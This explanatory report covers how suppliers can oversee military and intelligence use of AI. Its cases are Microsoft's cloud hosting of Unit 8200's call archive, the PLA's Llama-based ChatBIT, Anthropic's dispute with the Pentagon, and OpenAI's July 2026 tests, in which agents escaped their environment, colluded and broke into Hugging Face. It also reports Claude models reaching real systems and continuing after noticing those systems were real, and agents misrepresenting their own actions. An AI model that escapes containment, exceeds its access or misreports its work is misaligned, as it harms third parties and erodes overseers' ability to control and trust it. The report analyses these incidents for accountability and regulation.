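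Three Israeli intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had used its archive of phone calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the archive had also saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft later found that Israel's defence ministry had been using AI services as well as storage, but did not disclose how the ministry had used the AI. The army said that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law. It also denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

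### Why Microsoft's first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see the Israeli government's cloud systems that other companies run.

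Neither blind spot covered the call archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers. After the August report, the company opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their content in this kind of investigation. They looked instead at Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, so the company disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

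Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy promises. Those promises explain why Microsoft had not listened to the recordings, but they don't explain the whole failure, because the evidence behind the September decision came from Microsoft's own business records and much of it presumably existed in May. One leaked document described daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft insists that it knew nothing about the surveillance of civilians.

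Both accounts could be partly true if people in Tel Aviv knew things that headquarters did not. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior figures at Microsoft worried that some employees of the subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Some staff also hold security clearances from foreign governments, which may limit what they can tell their own managers. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask further, since it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

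Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles foreign clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees who suspect misuse. The EFF, a digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in May in asking Microsoft to publish its findings, but the summary is only five pages long. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the data itself and that the summary does not mention the managers who had left Microsoft Israel.

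### What Unit 8200 lost

The unit seems to have lost little. According to The Guardian's sources, it moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, more than six weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Military officials told the Times of Israel's correspondent that the unit had backed everything up, according to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the August report had given them plenty of warning. Microsoft also continued to sell other services to the Israeli military.

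Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army commented, and it is not publicly known where the recordings went. The unit could also buy its own servers. One source claimed that this would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's, although others thought the archive was too big for military servers alone. Another cloud company would at least have account records to check, but no supplier would be watching the unit's storage if it used its own servers.

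Suppliers that cut off customers may therefore lose the power to do so. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, warns that security agencies could stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. Berger still wants companies to act as a check on surveillance, because courts and government watchdogs tend to defer to the security services. This role is awkward for companies because they profit from selling to the same services.

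European law was another possible check. In 2022, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. It also feared that lawsuits might force foreign providers to hand over data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained about the archive to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Unlike Microsoft, the commission can impose fines. But if the recordings left Europe in early August 2025, it will have to rely largely on Microsoft's business records.

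### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had turned Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for military decision-makers, according to the report (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

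The work came to light because the researchers had published it in a Chinese journal months earlier. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes several similar papers. Researchers at AVIC, a state aviation company, used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that it raised the score in a simulation by about 25 to 31%. A team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO was exploring using Llama to control simulated troops. None of the researchers hid their use of an American model, perhaps because researchers get credit for publishing and nobody in China was likely to punish them for it.

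If ChatBIT's developers had not published their work, Meta would probably never have known about it. Open publications may also become a less reliable way to find such projects. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false material to mislead Western analysts.

ChatBIT does not seem to have been very capable. The researchers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on measures that compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, but these are a poor guide to whether an officer could rely on the answer. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether the army had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called its 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the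 ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most large models. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers were adapting a model that had already learned from general text.

Adapting a model can be very cheap. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers used low-rank adaptation, a standard technique that leaves the original model alone and trains a small addition to it. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. If one of these, *W*, has *d* rows and *k* columns, full retraining can change all *d* × *k* numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead adds the product of two thin tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns:

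*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *BA*

Only *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers then need training. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table and an *r* of 8, that is 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million, or about 0.3%. A team could do this with a few chips, so an unusual hardware order is unlikely to reveal the work, and export rules on chips and remote computing would do little to stop it.

Meta's licence prohibited the work. Its terms ruled out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and weapons development. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized". Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Meta could complain publicly and, in principle, sue, but enforcing the licence would probably have required a Chinese court to act against part of China's own army. Meta also had no account to suspend and no way to delete the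 researchers' copy.

Meta loosened its policy that same month, opening Llama to US government agencies, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. China's army also needs American models less now, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released capable open-weight models. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by a Georgetown University research centre, found that 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most AI-related military contracts in its dataset were state-owned companies or defence research institutions. Such suppliers may know a great deal about what the army is building, but they are unlikely to object to it or tell anyone abroad.

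### What a supplier can see and do

Microsoft's position differs from Meta's because their customers get the technology in different ways. Software that runs on the customer's own servers is an intermediate case.

| How the customer gets the technology | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can do about misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services on the supplier's cloud, as with Unit 8200 | Who the customer is, what it buys, where it stores data and how much; the content too, if the supplier's promises allow | Ask questions, then disable the service |
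| Software installed on the customer's own servers | The sale and any requests for support, but not the use | Refuse further sales and support |
| An open-weight model, as with ChatBIT | At most, who downloaded it | Protest, or sue if it can identify and reach the user |

Cloud records are limited evidence because ordinary customers can produce similar ones. A film archive also stores thousands of terabytes, and a call centre keeps recordings of phone calls. Microsoft's records became informative because the customer was an intelligence service and journalists had described what to look for. A customer could also rent through a front company to avoid questions, much as Aum Shinrikyo used front companies for its purchases.

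Microsoft might have found the recordings sooner by inspecting customers' files, but hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties store confidential material on the same cloud. If the company routinely searched that material for signs of military misuse, its employees could read it, and a government might order the company to hand over what they found. Customers with the most to hide would also be the first to encrypt their files with keys that Microsoft does not hold, so the searches would mainly expose customers who had taken no precautions.

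Closer checks on a small group of customers would intrude much less on privacy. Microsoft's promised review of national security contracts is a step in that direction, because the company can ask an intelligence agency what it plans to store before any data arrives, though it would still have to take some answers on trust. The process may also be unfair, because Microsoft writes the rules, investigates the breach and decides the penalty. In 2025 it gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services legitimately, but no independent body reviewed Microsoft's decision.

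Open-weight models avoid the privacy problem. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals for flaws, and a small company doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise prices or cut off access. All these benefits depend on the user's independence from the developer, which also prevents the developer from noticing misuse.

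Open release looks reasonable for a model like the one behind ChatBIT. The Chinese army apparently gained little from it and could probably have found a substitute. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". The case for open release is weaker for a model that can break into networks by itself, because the developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies. Microsoft was able to change its mind about Unit 8200 almost four years after Sariel met Nadella, but the developer of an open-weight model has to consider military uses before release, when it knows least about who will use the model and how.

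### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

A supplier's terms are harder to enforce against its own government. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models for military purposes in 2024. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on lethal autonomous warfare and the other on the surveillance of Americans, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Yet the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

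The dispute was therefore more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. His complaint has a reasonable basis, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and an army can't easily make plans that depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. But a company is normally free to refuse a sale, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

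The Pentagon went further than buying elsewhere when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The military more often gives that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth issued two designations, each under a separate law. Anthropic was challenging one in the federal appeals court in Washington and the other in a federal court in California, according to its brief to the Washington court (Anthropic, 2026).

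In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked that designation in March and ruled against the government in August, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it could not punish the company more widely for refusing its demands.

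The appeals court in Washington sided with the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (quoted in MeriTalk). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. The rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's victory in California did not end its exclusion from military contracts.

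Anthropic's terms meant that the company did not have to support uses it had ruled out. They did not prevent the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another company's model, and a supplier that has lost a contract cannot tell whether this is happening. Hegseth's January strategy already favours models without usage restrictions, so the remaining suppliers are likely to be those that ask for fewer limits. Microsoft, by contrast, withdrew services from a foreign ministry and kept its other business with that ministry. An American company that did the same to the Pentagon would now risk losing all its military work, and perhaps spending months in court.

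## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested its models' hacking skills so that it could choose suitable safeguards. During the tests, AI agents left their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The testing had gone wrong more than once before the attack, apparently without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

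A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as other developers do in such tests, because testers learn little about what a criminal could do with a model if it refuses. This is a sensible way to measure a capability, but the version most able to attack someone may then exist only inside the company, where customers cannot encounter it.

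### Eight weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a cyber test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
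| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down | OpenAI's responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | OpenAI |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again, and break into Hugging Face from 11 July | Apparently nobody at first |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, stops it and reports it to law enforcement | Hugging Face and the police, but not who was responsible |
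| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to a separate intrusion by agents into its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | The public |

Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's reconstruction, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11 July. The agents took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

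OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its responders seem to have treated them as technical faults. They closed the holes they had found, reported a flaw to the software's maker and let the tests restart two days later. The leaders in charge of incidents did not see how much it mattered that the agents were communicating. Japan's police missed the pattern in Aum Shinrikyo's activities partly because each force held a different piece of the evidence. OpenAI's teams seem to have had a similar problem, although no legal boundaries separated them.

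On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attackers had reached its data. It did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. Accounts of how it found out differ. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. California's attorney general, who later sued, says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report suggests that both accounts are incomplete. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned a different intrusion, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face recognised the credentials, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, though perhaps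 later.

Officials heard about the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July but has not given the exact date. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. It is unclear whether OpenAI told any authority about its role before it told the public.

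Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. In early September, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that California had opened its own investigation. The earliest consequences were self-imposed, as OpenAI had by then shut down the prototype and announced that it would slow the development of new models.

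### What the victims noticed

Hugging Face uses AI to separate real threats from the false alarms its security software produces every day, and this system connected the signs of the intrusion. The company then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. For defenders, this is a point in favour of open release. The analysis took hours instead of days, but it did not reveal whose model had attacked.

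OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and halted all cyber tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the security firm that ran the test environment and also tested GPT-6 Astra, and the models did have access.

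In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It did this over four runs, and in each it continued after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is convenient for the models' developer, although the open internet connection does support it.

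The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search that brought the number of cases to four, all in tests that the same outside partner had built.

Hugging Face probably noticed the attack because it had good monitoring and the attack was enormous. Claude used basic techniques in a handful of runs, which would look much like the ordinary attacks any internet-connected company receives. Victims therefore can't be relied on to notice small incidents.

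Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI to recognise its own agents, OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic then informed organisations that had noticed nothing wrong. But Anthropic chose to search and to publish what it found. Outsiders could not easily have told whether a developer had searched and found nothing or had never searched.

### Six days of outside access

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour before it had finished its own investigation. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they should have been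 isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. No human could read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had misrepresented what it did, always on a small scale. This matters for oversight generally because an investigator who arrives weeks later has little to go on besides the developer's own logs.

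OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators' remit also did not include assessing how the company had conducted its own inquiry or whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

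Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI for its cooperation. They had planned to stay for two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back and gave them more data. They also say that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, they knew it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator who hopes to be invited again has a reason for restraint that an official with legal powers does not.

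Critics thought the terms were too narrow for OpenAI to take credit for an independent investigation. One wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. An airline cannot decide which days before a crash the Board may examine. If companies would not agree to such terms, the critic suggested, a law should compel them to admit investigators after sufficiently serious incidents.

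Excluding the earlier incidents in training was probably the most damaging restriction on the investigation. OpenAI's technical report says the company trained the prototype's agents during the weeks when agents had unintended access to each other and to the internet. Training may have rewarded some of the behaviour that later led to the attack. The investigators could describe what the agents did in July, but they were not asked to find out whether training had taught the agents to do it.

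METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR argues that this requires deep access. Reading transcripts would presumably not be enough, because tracing a behaviour to its origin means examining training records and running experiments on the models. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models, which would provide part of that access.

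A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a use for narrower ones that give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did that fairly well. But nobody outside OpenAI could require the company to allow a full investigation.

### What California alleges

Unlike METR, a state attorney general can demand documents. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has yet tested. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims the plaintiff thinks are true but has not yet proved.

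Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Bonta adds that OpenAI's agents have since been found to have entered other systems without permission, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

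OpenAI's technical report confirms some of the underlying facts. The company switched off safeguards, its staff saw warning signs from May onwards, and it restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. These facts do not prove that OpenAI knew the attack was coming. OpenAI could argue that before restarting it had repaired the faults it knew about, though Bonta could reply that it still had good reason to wait longer than two days.

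OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Bonta's press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The public had heard of far fewer. On 28 July OpenAI had mentioned four accounts on other services that its agents used during the attack, and "a few" more in other tests. It later disclosed six further cases of concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

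These figures may not measure the same thing. "Losing control" could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a company, and 80 minor lapses would be less worrying than three more attacks like the one in July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the inquiry produced a number that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

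OpenAI disputes the overall picture. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, which seems to contradict the claim of stonewalling. The court may have to look at the correspondence to decide who is right.

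Anthropic's incidents, though much smaller, give some support to the complaint about being singled out. Four days before Bonta sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a series of autonomous attacks and similar events, including a false report that an AI model made to the Philadelphia police.

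### Why California relied on general law

Bonta's case rests on two laws that are not specific to AI. One of them, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant it to. Under this theory, the court would compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did.

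The other theory is public nuisance, which California defines roughly as harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can ask a court to stop it. California cities and counties have used the same theory to make companies pay for removing lead paint from older houses. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This may be the harder theory to prove, because the known attack mainly hurt one company. A court might also worry that under so broad a definition, any business with poor computer security could be a public nuisance. Bonta's best answer is that OpenAI deliberately built and tested systems that could attack, which an ordinary business with poor security does not do.

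General law had the advantage of covering a company's conduct at any stage, including research on a model it will never release. It also does not require proof that anyone wanted to attack Hugging Face. Hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and a prosecutor would struggle to find such a person here. Hugging Face could in principle have sued for its losses, but it chose to work with OpenAI, which gave it access to a programme for trusted security users. Without a state lawsuit, nobody with the power to investigate before suing might have sued over the July attack.

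Bonta had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks, the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct and pay civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who received one. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties because it would directly affect the company's research, but a judge would need expert help to write the order and check whether OpenAI was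 obeying it.

Relying on general law also has drawbacks. Companies learn what counts as unfair or as a nuisance only after a court has ruled, and different states may make conflicting demands. The deception theory could also encourage secrecy. Much of the case depends on OpenAI's public assurances about its testing, so a company that had published nothing would be harder to sue for deception, and OpenAI's competitors may decide to promise less. The nuisance theory avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself, but it still needs evidence of that danger. If the agents had stayed in their test environment, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, and Bonta would probably never have heard of the prototype.

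## What AI laws cover before release in Europe and California

Two AI laws that might have covered the July tests were already in force when California sued OpenAI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Both place some duties on developers of the largest models before release. But SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models.

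### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Most of its duties begin when a company places an AI system or model on the European market, or puts a system into service there, wherever the company is based. *Article 2 Scope*, an online copy of the article as amended in 2026, contains three exclusions that matter for secret work.

- **Military, defence and national security.** The Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells or uses exclusively for these purposes. A private contractor benefits from this exclusion as much as a ministry does.
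- **Scientific research.** The Act does not apply to systems or models that a developer builds and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Research and testing before release.** The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

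The word "exclusively" narrows the military exclusion. Targeting software made only for armies is exempt, but a company that sells the same software to police forces has to comply for that use. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them. So a developer that sells a model to the public probably keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry also buys it, although the ministry's use of it stays outside the Act.

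The word "sole" similarly limits the research exclusion. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) compares the exclusion with the EU's chemicals regulation, which relaxes some rules for scientific research under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development separately. By analogy, a laboratory could train a small model to study deception without complying with the AI Act, but would have to comply if it used a model to help build its next commercial one. Pistillo concedes that scale is an unreliable guide, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but used purely for science.

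The Act's limit on real-world testing may not cover an AI agent that escapes and attacks a company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. One example is a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients. OpenAI's agents fit this definition badly because OpenAI had meant to keep them in a simulation.

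### The duties on the largest models

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so for a model intended for the European market this notice can be due before training ends.

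Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets specific reporting deadlines. Signatories report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

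California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Researchers commonly estimate the compute needed to train a language model as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European threshold. A laboratory with 1,000 H100 chips, each managing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach the European threshold and almost eight years to reach the Californian one.

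A laboratory that starts from an open-weight model can skip most of this work. SB 53 covers a developer only if it used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on the European duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The hypothetical security company could therefore adapt a very capable open-weight model to break into hospitals without reaching either threshold.

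The AI Office has been able to enforce the European duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model with help from independent experts and, if necessary, access to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to hand over documents or provide access is itself an offence.

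The Act expressly allows the AI Office to restrict models from the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Office cannot do this, but he seems to be mistaken. However, taking a model off the market achieves nothing if its developer never put it there, so this power would have done little about OpenAI's prototype.

The AI Office also has few people for the work. Pisonero Hernández reports for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

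### Whether the Act covers the 2026 tests

OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the July damage. On a plain reading, the company was doing research and testing before release, so the Act did not apply. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, supports this reading by specifying that the duties on general-purpose models apply once the models are on the market.

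The European Commission takes a broader view, telling Tech Policy Press that developers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its large training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

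Pistillo, writing before the attack, makes the most careful argument for the Commission's conclusion. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. If the system contains one of the company's general-purpose models, the same recital treats that model as being on the market. Companies nearly always build their internal models into systems, because a model without tools or permissions can do little useful work. On this argument, the testing exclusion ends and the model is covered when a developer's European staff begin using it in their daily work, even if no customer ever uses it.

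OpenAI would still have good defences. The Commission would have to show that the company used the prototype in Europe, and that running hacking tests on it counted as use rather than testing. The recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An attack on another company may well affect people's rights, but OpenAI did not intend the attack. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use.

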